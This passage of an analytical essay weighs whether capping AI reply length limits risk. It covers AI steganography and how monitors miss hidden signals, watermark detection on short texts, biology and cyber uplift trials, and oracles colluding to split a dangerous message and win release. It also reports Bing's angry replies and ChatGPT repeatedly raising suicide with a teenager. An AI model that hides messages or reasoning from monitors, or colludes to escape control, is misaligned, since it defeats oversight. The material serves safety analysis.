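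The choice between one lantern and two carries a single bit. That was enough because the watchers in Charlestown already knew who was moving and what the lanterns stood for. A stranger who saw the same lights would have learned almost nothing. People still use signals like this, such as letting a friend's phone ring once to mean "come down now".

The value of a bit depends on what the receiver has to decide and how sure they already are. Suppose a commander must guard one of two routes and thinks the enemy is equally likely to take either. Without a signal, he has a 50% chance of guarding the right one. If lanterns reliably show him which route the enemy is taking, that one bit raises his chance to 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points. If he had already been 95% sure of the route, the same bit would have added only 5 points.

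With more options, one bit helps less. If there are n equally likely options and the signal holds k bits, the receiver's chance of picking the right one is at most

2ᵏ / n

One bit therefore raises a one-in-1,024 chance to only two in 1,024. A length limit can help when the reader needs many bits. By the earlier estimate, a ten-word reply can hide about 23 bits. If the secret is a random 128-bit encryption key, 23 bits still leave 2¹⁰⁵ possible keys, more than anyone could try. But if the reader only needs to know whether to act today, one bit is enough, and the same reply can hide 22 more.

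Extra length may not help two parties who have not agreed on anything in advance. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* gives some evidence for this from AI models. Under ordinary conditions, the models could not pass even short encoded messages without a monitor noticing. They could succeed when the researchers gave them extra help, such as private space to work in and a chance to agree on an encoding scheme.

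### Measuring hidden content by its usefulness

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define hidden content by its value. They compare two readers of the same text. The receiver can decode whatever the text hides, and the sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who can't. An auditor sets both readers a task and scores each of them with and without the text:

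I(receiver) = receiver's score with the text − receiver's score without it

I(sentinel) = sentinel's score with the text − sentinel's score without it

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

Each score is the best average result a reader of that kind can reach. If the gap is above zero, the text contains something useful that only the receiver can extract. Dividing the gap by I(receiver) gives the share of the text's usefulness that the sentinel misses.

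In the lantern example, the commander improves from 50% to 100%, so I(receiver) is 50 points. A passer-by who doesn't know the code stays at 50%, so the gap is 50 points and the missed share is 100%. If the passer-by partly guessed the meaning and reached 60%, the gap would be 40 points and the missed share 80%. A long French text shown to two people who read only English has a gap of zero, however many bits it contains.

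Older definitions, such as Cachin's test from the previous section, compare the text with a sample of innocent text. This works poorly for language models, especially for the reasoning they write before answering, because collecting innocent samples requires already knowing which samples are innocent. Samples from another model are a poor substitute, since normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods. Overseers can look up the probabilities that a suspect model gives to its own words, but if the model learned during training to hide messages, those probabilities already include that habit.

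A definition based on innocent text also can't be used to detect a perfectly hidden message. Anwar and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at what readers do, since a hidden message is useless to a receiver who never acts on it.

The measure was tested on models deliberately trained to write in code. In one task, a model kept track of a series of coin flips and used code words for heads and tails in its reasoning. A sentinel that had learned none of the code words missed 92% of the reasoning's usefulness. One that had learned half missed 29%, and an exact copy of the receiver missed almost none.

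Another test used a version of GPT-4.1 trained to reason in a cipher. Ordinary GPT-4.1 recovered more from the ciphered text than the newer GPT-5 did. One explanation is that models from the same family share habits their developers didn't intend, although GPT-5's stricter safety training may also have made it less willing to try. If the first explanation is right, two copies of a model might understand each other without having agreed on a code.

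The measure depends on the auditor choosing the right task, which means guessing what the hidden content is for. In one experiment, a cipher scrambled letters but left digits unchanged. The gap was near zero when the readers had to solve math problems, and large when they had to spot remarks showing that the model knew someone was testing it. A receiver could also escape detection by waiting until the audit is over or by deliberately doing badly. And a gap can appear when nothing is hidden, because the sentinel is less capable.

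Some coded signals aren't hidden by this definition. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications from biased data in which English applicants were always rejected. The summaries could not mention nationality, so the model learned to describe those applicants in a more negative tone. An untrained version of the model could predict the decisions from the summaries equally well, both at 88%, so there was no positive gap. A word cap would probably not have removed the signal, because negative descriptions don't need more words than positive ones.

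The main consequence for length limits is that the gap doesn't depend directly on the amount of hidden text. Anwar and colleagues point out that a single decisive bit can produce a large gap, while a lot of irrelevant hidden content produces almost none.

### What models can hide so far

Whether AI systems can send such signals depends on how much they have to hide. *StegoBench* tested 18 published schemes for hiding information in text to see which ones models could learn from worked examples. Training succeeded when a scheme required only local choices between tokens. In the two most successful schemes, which rely on word choice, the models got between 0.2% and 3.2% of the hidden bits wrong. Schemes that required control over a text's structure or overall statistics were much less reliable, and several collapsed during training. Larger models often did no better than small ones.

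This is unwelcome news for a length limit, because a cap leaves room for the kind of scheme that models learn best.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested the ability to hide a message separately from the ability to hide reasoning. In the first test, 34 models had to embed a sequence of numbers in an answer to an unrelated question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on short sequences. When the sequence had four digits in total, it embedded 92% of the numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right 54% of the time. Its accuracy per number fell to 79% at eight digits, 29% at 16 and 12% at 50.

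Opus 4.5 perfectly embedded sequences of eight single-digit numbers. The model had to place all eight digits, but each message held very little information because the numbers rose in equal steps, which eight single digits can hardly do except in a run such as 1 to 8. An AI monitor that didn't know the scheme flagged only about one in a hundred of Opus 4.5's single-digit answers.

In the second, much harder test, five models had to work through a problem in secret while appearing to answer a different question. A model succeeded only if it reached the right answer without the monitor noticing, on a problem it couldn't solve without working through it. Across the 18 combinations of model and task that Karpov tried, the success rate never exceeded 11%, and in most it was zero. Overall, the models did better when they wrote 400 periods before answering. Although they could hide a number someone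 gave them, they couldn't sustain hidden reasoning.

Karpov used only prompts, which may not bring out everything a model could learn with training, and developers have since released stronger models. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, tested newer models and trained some of them. The divide between hiding messages and hiding reasoning remained, though it was no longer absolute. In one training run, a model learned to hide messages almost perfectly within about a hundred steps. Hidden reasoning reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained models on worked examples, hidden reasoning took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps to learn as hidden messages, and some models never learned it.

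The exception was a task whose answers were repetitive and full of arbitrary choices, which made hiding easy. On that task, GPT-5.5 kept a hidden calculation going for 24 steps without any special training. It got the final answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models that Schulz and colleagues tested in the same way failed.

A word limit probably hinders hidden reasoning, because each step needs some text to hide in. A signal of a few bits needs much less text, and sending one relies on a skill that models already have.

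### Short texts give detectors less to work with

Shortening a text removes evidence that overseers could use to detect a hidden signal. This matters if a short text can still carry a useful signal and overseers hope to detect it instead of preventing it. Watermarks offer a harmless way to see how much evidence is lost. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output so that software can later recognize the text as AI-generated.

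In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, software splits the vocabulary at random before each token. It favors the tokens in one part, called the green list, so they appear more often than they otherwise would. The detector can recreate every split, and it counts how many tokens came from the green list. If the list is half of the vocabulary, a text of T tokens with G green ones gets the score

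z = 2(G − T/2) / √T

Text without a watermark should be about half green, which gives a score near zero. If 75% of the tokens are green, G is 0.75T and the formula becomes

z = 0.5√T

The score is then 2 at 16 tokens, 4 at 64 and 8 at 256. The detector needs four times as much text to double the score.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a score of 4 as an example threshold, which wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. A score of 2 is much weaker evidence. A 16-token text gets that score if 12 of its tokens are green, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 16 tosses about 4% of the time.

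The table applies the formula to several word caps. The last column shows the score if every token were green.

| Words | Tokens | Average score, 75% green | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 65 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 200 | 260 | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 650 | 12.7 | 25.5 |

A ten-word reply can never reach the threshold of 4, however strong the watermark is. At fifty words the average score is almost exactly 4, so the detector would miss about half of the watermarked replies. At 200 words it would catch nearly all of them.

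Cutting a reply from 200 words to 50 removes three quarters of its hidden capacity but only halves its detection score. However, the remaining capacity is more than enough for someone who wants to send one bit, while the detection score still has to reach 4.

Measurements fit the square-root pattern fairly well. *TANGO* (2026) describes a watermark that scores pairs of tokens. In a test on 200 texts, the estimated slope was 0.48, close to the 0.5 in the example. At that slope, the score should reach 4 at about 69 pairs. The texts needed about 78 because the watermark was weaker near the beginning.

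Detection is harder still in predictable text, because the watermark can't change a word that is almost certain to come next. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked texts at 200 tokens, and most of those they missed were highly predictable. A chatbot's answers tend to be more predictable than other text, so they may need to be longer than the lengths in the table for a watermark to be detected.

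### Recent work on watermarking short texts

Some watermarks also carry a label, such as a number that identifies the user who requested the text. Recovering the label takes more evidence than detecting the watermark alone. *XMark* (2026) reports that all existing methods of this type need enough tokens to work reliably.

*Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) still describes reliable watermarking of texts under 200 tokens as an open challenge. Its method recovers labels of 16 to 24 bits almost perfectly from 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A 24-bit label can distinguish almost 17 million users. The method also does well at 127 tokens with base models, which haven't been trained as chatbots. Results on very short texts were worse with some models trained to follow instructions, again because those models' word choices are more predictable.

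European rules now allow for this problem. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. A grace period for older systems ended on December 2, 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how to comply. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final version calls for a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and exempts "very short text". A chatbot limited to fifty words per reply would stay well below 200 tokens, so its developer could apparently follow the code without watermarking its replies.

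Even 200 tokens may be too few to detect a watermark once someone edits the text. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a watermark in which each test depends on a token and the four before it. If an editor changes one token in ten at random, a test still works only if all five tokens are unchanged, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The detector can't separate damaged tests from intact ones, so the damaged ones weaken the overall signal. With that amount of editing, it confirmed the watermark in 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens and 90% at 3,200. The simulated text was much simpler than real language, so these figures are only a rough guide.

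Watermarks are also easier to detect than the unknown signals overseers may be searching for, because the exact pattern is known in advance.

Anwar and colleagues' proposed comparison of readers depends less on the length of the text, but it needs repeated trials. A receiver that is guessing between two equally likely options has a one in 1,024 chance of picking correctly ten times in a row, but a one in two chance of picking correctly once. Overseers would therefore learn very little from a signal that the receiver needs only once, like the one in Boston.

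## Dangerous knowledge in brief answers

The third premise of the argument for length limits, that dangerous knowledge needs space, is only partly true. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated data hazards, which come from specifics such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea without the details. A blueprint won't fit in fifty words, but a general idea will, and it may be all that "a suitably prepared developer" needs.

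Bostrom also described an attention hazard, the risk created by pointing to an idea that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has many options to consider, and naming a promising one shortens the search. Attempts at secrecy can backfire for a similar reason. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable, so even a refusal to answer can reveal information.

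Bostrom set out to list the kinds of hazard, not to estimate how common or serious they are, so his list shows only that a brief answer can be dangerous.

### Knowing that the bomb worked

The best-known example of a dangerous idea that takes very few words is that an atomic bomb can be built. Bostrom mentions it in passing, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener had made the argument in the early years of the Cold War, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He compared science to codebreaking, where the most important thing to know is that the message isn't gibberish. Similarly, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener concluded that the one secret about the bomb that the United States might have kept was that building one was possible.

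That secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so it holds at most one bit. The "fifty per cent" is a figure of speech, though, and Wiener expected other countries to succeed within a few years because capable scientists and laboratories already existed around the world. Someone with neither would have gained almost nothing from the same bit. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but its spies had also supplied design details, so the case can't show how much the bare fact helped.

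Wiener's own war work illustrates how much time a short hint can save. A type of equation he had helped to solve also came up in at least two unrelated military projects. Because of secrecy, the people on each project had to find the solution themselves, which took six months to a year and probably more. A brief pointer to the existing solution might have saved much of that time, but only for people who could already follow the mathematics.

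### What the asker already knows

The danger of an answer depends on how much it helps the recipient do something harmful, and a short answer can help a lot if the recipient already knows most of what they need. Suppose a mechanic has traced a fault in a car to one of two parts. The answer "the fuel pump" is enough to tell the mechanic which part is faulty. Twenty pages on how engines work would teach the mechanic nothing, and a beginner who learned a great deal from them would still be unable to repair the car.

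Confirmations and corrections can be especially short. Someone who doubts a correct plan needs only a "yes", and someone whose plan contains one mistake needs only to be told what it is.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring harmful leakage by how much an AI's answers raise the asker's confidence in the correct answer to a harmful question. The measure doesn't depend on how long the answers are. It gives more weight to cases where the asker ends up nearly certain, so going from 10% to 90% sure counts for more than going from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that safeguards which limit this kind of leakage make a model less useful to honest users, because honest and malicious users want some of the same knowledge.

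The measure is hard to apply to a public chatbot because its developer rarely knows what a user believed beforehand. A change in belief also differs from a change in ability, since people can know what to do and still fail when they try it.

### Skill in the laboratory

Researchers study ability by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and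 OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

The main test was whether participants could complete a sequence of three core tasks. The table compares the results with what the researchers expected when planning the trial, and also includes one routine task from the sequence.

| Share who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, expected | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core sequence, actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |
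| One routine task, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| One routine task, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out that the AI gave a useful amount of help. On the routine task, the AI group's lead was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session.

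Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants got this help through long exchanges, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 over the whole trial. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, about a million words. Heavier use did not reliably predict success on the routine task, which suggests that laboratory skill is not mainly a matter of getting enough text. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

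Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Over time, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier pilot study, recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It defines real uplift as AI raising a beginner's practical skill enough to do a complex task competently, rather than merely describe it.

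These trials support part of the premise, because they show that hands-on skill is hard to put into words. But the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had no word cap, and most of them still failed because the work was difficult, which a limit on length would not change. A cap matters more for people who already have the skill and lack a piece of knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They are also the people most likely to understand a short answer.

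Some evidence suggests that novices can do better than Hong and colleagues found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that in internal studies by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), novices with access to AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The difficulty of laboratory work may therefore not be a permanent barrier. Hong and colleagues' trial also used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far more capable.

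### Help on a screen

AI has helped novices much more with biology problems they can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, usually did one task each, either with or without AI. The trial was only partly randomized.

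Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to about 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (2.63 to 6.87), but that is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. Scores with AI improved over time on most of the tasks, while scores without it hardly changed. Long exchanges therefore seem to have helped, although the researchers did not compare them with short ones.

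Zhang and colleagues think that error correction may have improved participants' scores more than explanation did. When asked what was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts and 12% chose finding errors. But in an analysis of their written responses, AI access raised the rate of major error corrections by 37 percentage points and had no significant effect on how often participants explained things independently. The interval for the increase is wide (6 to 67 points), and an AI model estimated how often corrections occurred. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a length cap could remove the explanations that users like and still leave many of the corrections that help them.

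One exception was a long design problem on which the AI group scored no better than the other group (0.53 against 0.58). Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had already supplied what AI would otherwise have helped people find. This result is less certain because the models refused some requests and something was accidentally left out of the participants' instructions.

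AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a result similar to the overall finding. Non-experts who used AI to write a plan for a laboratory procedure had 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used only the internet. A complete plan is long, so it fits the premise better than a correction does.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, separated these two kinds of help. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers, most of them from Amazon, compared people with some relevant education in three groups:

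- One group wrote a hypothetical plan with AI from the start.
- Another wrote a plan using only public tools such as a search engine.
- The last group began with public tools and revised its plan with AI on a second day.

Comparing the first group with people who had only public tools measures how much the AI helped people create a plan, and comparing the last group's two versions measures how much it helped them improve one. The second comparison is closer to a short correction, although the study did not limit the length of the AI's answers.

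Expert reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools in only one of the four weapon domains. An AI can therefore write detailed, expert-level text that adds little to what a person could have found without it.

Comparing a new AI model with an existing one is a stricter test of what it adds than comparing it with a search engine, which matters as more models become available. In a small trial, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared novices' plans made with the company's unreleased Beam model against plans made with Kimi K3, an existing model. The difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

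AI doesn't necessarily improve people's performance much on computer-based tasks either. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of a series of challenges, and half the participants had access to AI. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant.

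Novices gained the most on the first questions in each series. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or enough motivation to continue. So a few early answers may matter more than their share of the total text would suggest. The trial doesn't show how long those answers had to be.

None of these trials tested a word cap. Most of the measured help came through hours or weeks of use, but people could ask as much as they liked, so they may not have needed that much use to get the same help.

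### Safeguards that judge content

Developers' published safeguards in this area depend mainly on the topic of a request or answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to a restricted group.

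Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, determine when the safeguards apply. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reports that Anthropic redirects certain sensitive queries from Fable 5 to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that users can always see when this happens.

If a developer replaced a content-based safeguard with a fifty-word cap, a student could no longer get a long essay on the immune system, but a harmful ten-word correction would get through. A content-based safeguard can allow the essay and block the correction. It has to consider the question as well as the answer, because whether a bare "yes" is harmful depends on what was asked.

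Even then, a classifier can't tell how much the asker already knows. Anthropic partly addresses this by controlling access, and HLTH reports that selected biology researchers can use Mythos 5. One person may therefore get an answer that another can't. Access depends on trust, since a trained biologist could do more with a short answer than almost anyone else.

Content-based safeguards also block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones. Half of the AI users in Aguirre and colleagues' trial met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. About 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards for certain harmful requests as they did with a model released six months earlier, but it found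 weaknesses in every system it tested.

A word cap could serve as a backup when a classifier misses something. It would work best against help that requires a single long reply, such as a complete laboratory plan, and would do little against a confirmation or a correction.

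## Many short messages

The last premise of the argument for length limits is that a limit on each message also limits the total. This requires a limit on the number of messages, since a laboratory plan too long for one fifty-word reply can be split across twenty. It also requires that messages that are harmless individually stay harmless when combined.

### Two safe answers that are unsafe together

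Armstrong and O'Rourke show how the second requirement can fail. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying one takes 10 bits. They might ask one low-bandwidth oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the remaining 5. Each oracle chooses one of 32 messages, so together they select one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 answers.

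People have vetted the list L of 32 answers, but they read the answers in pairs, and nobody has vetted the 1,024 possible pairs (L × L). At half a minute each, reading the 32 single answers takes 16 minutes and reading all the pairs takes about eight and a half hours. Four oracles can produce 32⁴ combinations, about a million, which would take a year to read without a break.

The oracles also have a reason to exploit this. Each can supply half of a dangerous message, and if reading the whole message leads people to release them, both get far more reward than they would have for correct answers.

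Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to finish with each answer before asking for the next. People check the first oracle's answer, reward it and shut it down before starting the second, so the first oracle gains nothing from what the second one writes. Suppose a machine has 32 modules with 32 parts each, and one part is faulty. The first oracle names a module, an engineer tests it and confirms the fault is there, and the second oracle names the part. The method fails for the combination to a safe if nobody can check the first half without trying the whole combination.

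This remedy removes the oracles' incentive to cooperate, but the reader still receives 10 bits of information. It also depends on each oracle caring only about its own answer. A conversation with an ordinary chatbot is much less controlled, because one system writes all the replies and people seldom check each one before asking the next question.

### Four levels of limit

A service can limit how much an AI writes per message, per conversation, per user or in total. The table shows how much an AI could write at each level if each reply had a 50-word limit and users had Bing's original allowance of five turns per session and 50 per day.

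| Level | Most the AI could write | Harm the limit could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 50 words | A complete harmful plan in one reply |
| Conversation | 250 words | Persuasion that builds up as a conversation continues |
| User | 2,500 words a day | Repeated persuasion, and knowledge gathered step by step |
| Whole service | 2,500 words a day for every user | Theft of very large files |

Limiting the length of each message does little to reduce persuasion if the reader continues the conversation. The AI that researchers limited to about 55 words per reply made roughly 3.4 checkable claims per 100 words. At that rate, it would need 20 replies to make the 37 claims that the unlimited AI made in six or seven. A five-turn conversation would limit it to about nine claims, but 50 turns in a day would allow more than 90. The real numbers would probably be lower, because the AI would run out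 of good points and readers would lose patience.

A user who reaches a conversation's length limit can start another one. The model doesn't remember the first conversation unless the service stores memories, but the user still remembers what they read. A limit on conversation length therefore can't stop someone from collecting a plan in pieces.

Limits on each user come closer to limiting the total, but only if they are tight enough. The AI users in the largest laboratory trial with novices sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so a limit of 50 would not have affected the average participant. It would have made a large difference to Allan Brooks, who exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT in less than a month. With 50-word replies and 50 turns a day, ChatGPT could have written at most 75,000 words to him in 30 days. Nobody knows whether that would have been enough to convince him.

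Some harms come from sending very little text to each of a great many people. A campaign that sends one short reminder to each of 8 million voters would stay within any reasonable limit per message, conversation or user. Only a limit on the whole service's output would affect it, and that limit would also restrict everyone else.

### Microsoft's cap on Bing chats

In 2023, Microsoft capped Bing use per conversation and per user to fix a fault in the chatbot. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) describes an exchange in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a journalist. Microsoft traced such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

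Few people had conversations that long. A spokesperson told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Microsoft's announcement of the cap, *The new Bing & Edge*, added that about 1% had 50 or more and that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text so it could no longer confuse the model.

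The cap was unpopular. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that Microsoft first raised it a week later, to six turns per session and 60 per day. The model had sometimes lost track of who had written what in long sessions, and Microsoft added a tagging system that helped with this, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. Microsoft raised the limits to 20 turns per session and 200 per day, and then, on June 1, 2023, to 30 and 300, according to Okemwa's (2023) *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

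Ending the session suited this problem because the cause was text in the model's input, which a new session removed. It also had little effect on most users. After Microsoft found a more direct fix, it could raise the daily limit sixfold in less than four months. Ending the session is less effective against manipulation, because a new session doesn't undo a change in the user's beliefs.

### Rules for long conversations

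Recent American laws treat long conversations as a risk to the user, and they mostly measure length in hours. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and some require providers to repeat the notice during long conversations.

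The usual interval between reminders is three hours. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists five states that require three-hour reminders for all users and four, including California, that require them only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require a reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. California's reminder must also suggest taking a break, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

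A reminder doesn't end the conversation, and the three hours between reminders are long enough for a dozen of the 14-minute conversations that changed people's minds in the persuasion experiments. Telling people that the writer is a machine may not help much either, since warnings about biased autocomplete didn't reduce its effect.

California went further on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that sets time limits on minors' use of chatbots. The law, which OpenAI supported, also requires chatbot operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In a California State Senate press release, the legislators behind the law said that ChatGPT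 had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he had. A cap on the length of each reply would not have prevented that repetition.

A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes the time limits as default settings that only a parent can change. A time limit only loosely restricts the total amount a child reads, since someone who reads 200 words a minute can read 12,000 words in an hour.

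ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes New York's latest law, which bans certain kinds of chatbot behavior with children. Such a ban can apply to every message, no matter how many a chatbot sends.

### A trait spread across thousands of number lists

Short messages can also add up when the reader is another AI model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) to find out when the effect occurs.

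Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers and separators, then trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" In the best result under the model's default instructions, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

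A filter that inspects one list at a time can find little evidence of a signal spread across many lists. Suppose a teacher writes the digit 7 in 11% of places instead of the usual 10%. A list of ten three-digit numbers has 30 digits, so it would average 3.3 sevens instead of 3, a difference far too small to notice. In 10,000 such lists, there would be about 33,000 sevens instead of 30,000, a difference 18 times the typical chance variation. Overseers who collected all the lists could detect this too, if they knew the normal frequency.

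Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the signal lies in simple frequencies like these. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of small models but only 5% to 36% in another, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter as well.

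It is a very inefficient way to send a message. Ten three-digit numbers hold at most about 100 bits, so 10,000 such lists could hold up to a million bits, yet they conveyed only a preference for one animal. More complex traits have taken even more examples. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), students learned to cheat at chess or to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, although none of their training data mentioned either.

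| Trait | Training examples | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming wolves (Nief and colleagues) | 10,000 number lists | 8.9% | 50.4% | – |
| Counting letters correctly (Dubiński and colleagues) | 11,000 ordinary answers | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Cheating at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | 100,000 number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |
| French after a female name (Dubiński and colleagues) | 90,000 number lists | – | 23.5% | – |

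The students did worse than their teachers in all of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. For the chess and French results in the table, the students also learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which convey much more than the chosen token. Another version of the French experiment used only the teacher's text and took 4.5 million number lists.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained and what instructions it receives. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The wolf preference was strong at some add-on sizes and absent at others, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when the researchers removed the instructions it had seen at the start of conversations in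 training. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behavior.

Tang and colleagues found this transfer in a wider range of conditions, including when they trained an entire small model. They also found it between different base models, where Cloud and colleagues had found none, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the typical increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

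They also found that when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a few hundred texts that the student saw repeatedly produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. In that setup the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so a cap on the teacher's words would not restrict anything.

When the student trains only on text, a limit on the number of training examples from one teacher might work. The limit would have to apply to the whole training set rather than to each output, since every list in these experiments was already short. It would also hinder developers who rely on large amounts of model-written training data.

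### Keeping model weights in the data center

A total limit has the best chance of working against the theft of model weights, because the weights of a leading model take up a terabyte (TB) or more. If a data center can send out only 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls every computer inside still needs ten days to remove 1 TB. In general, the minimum time is

T = W / U

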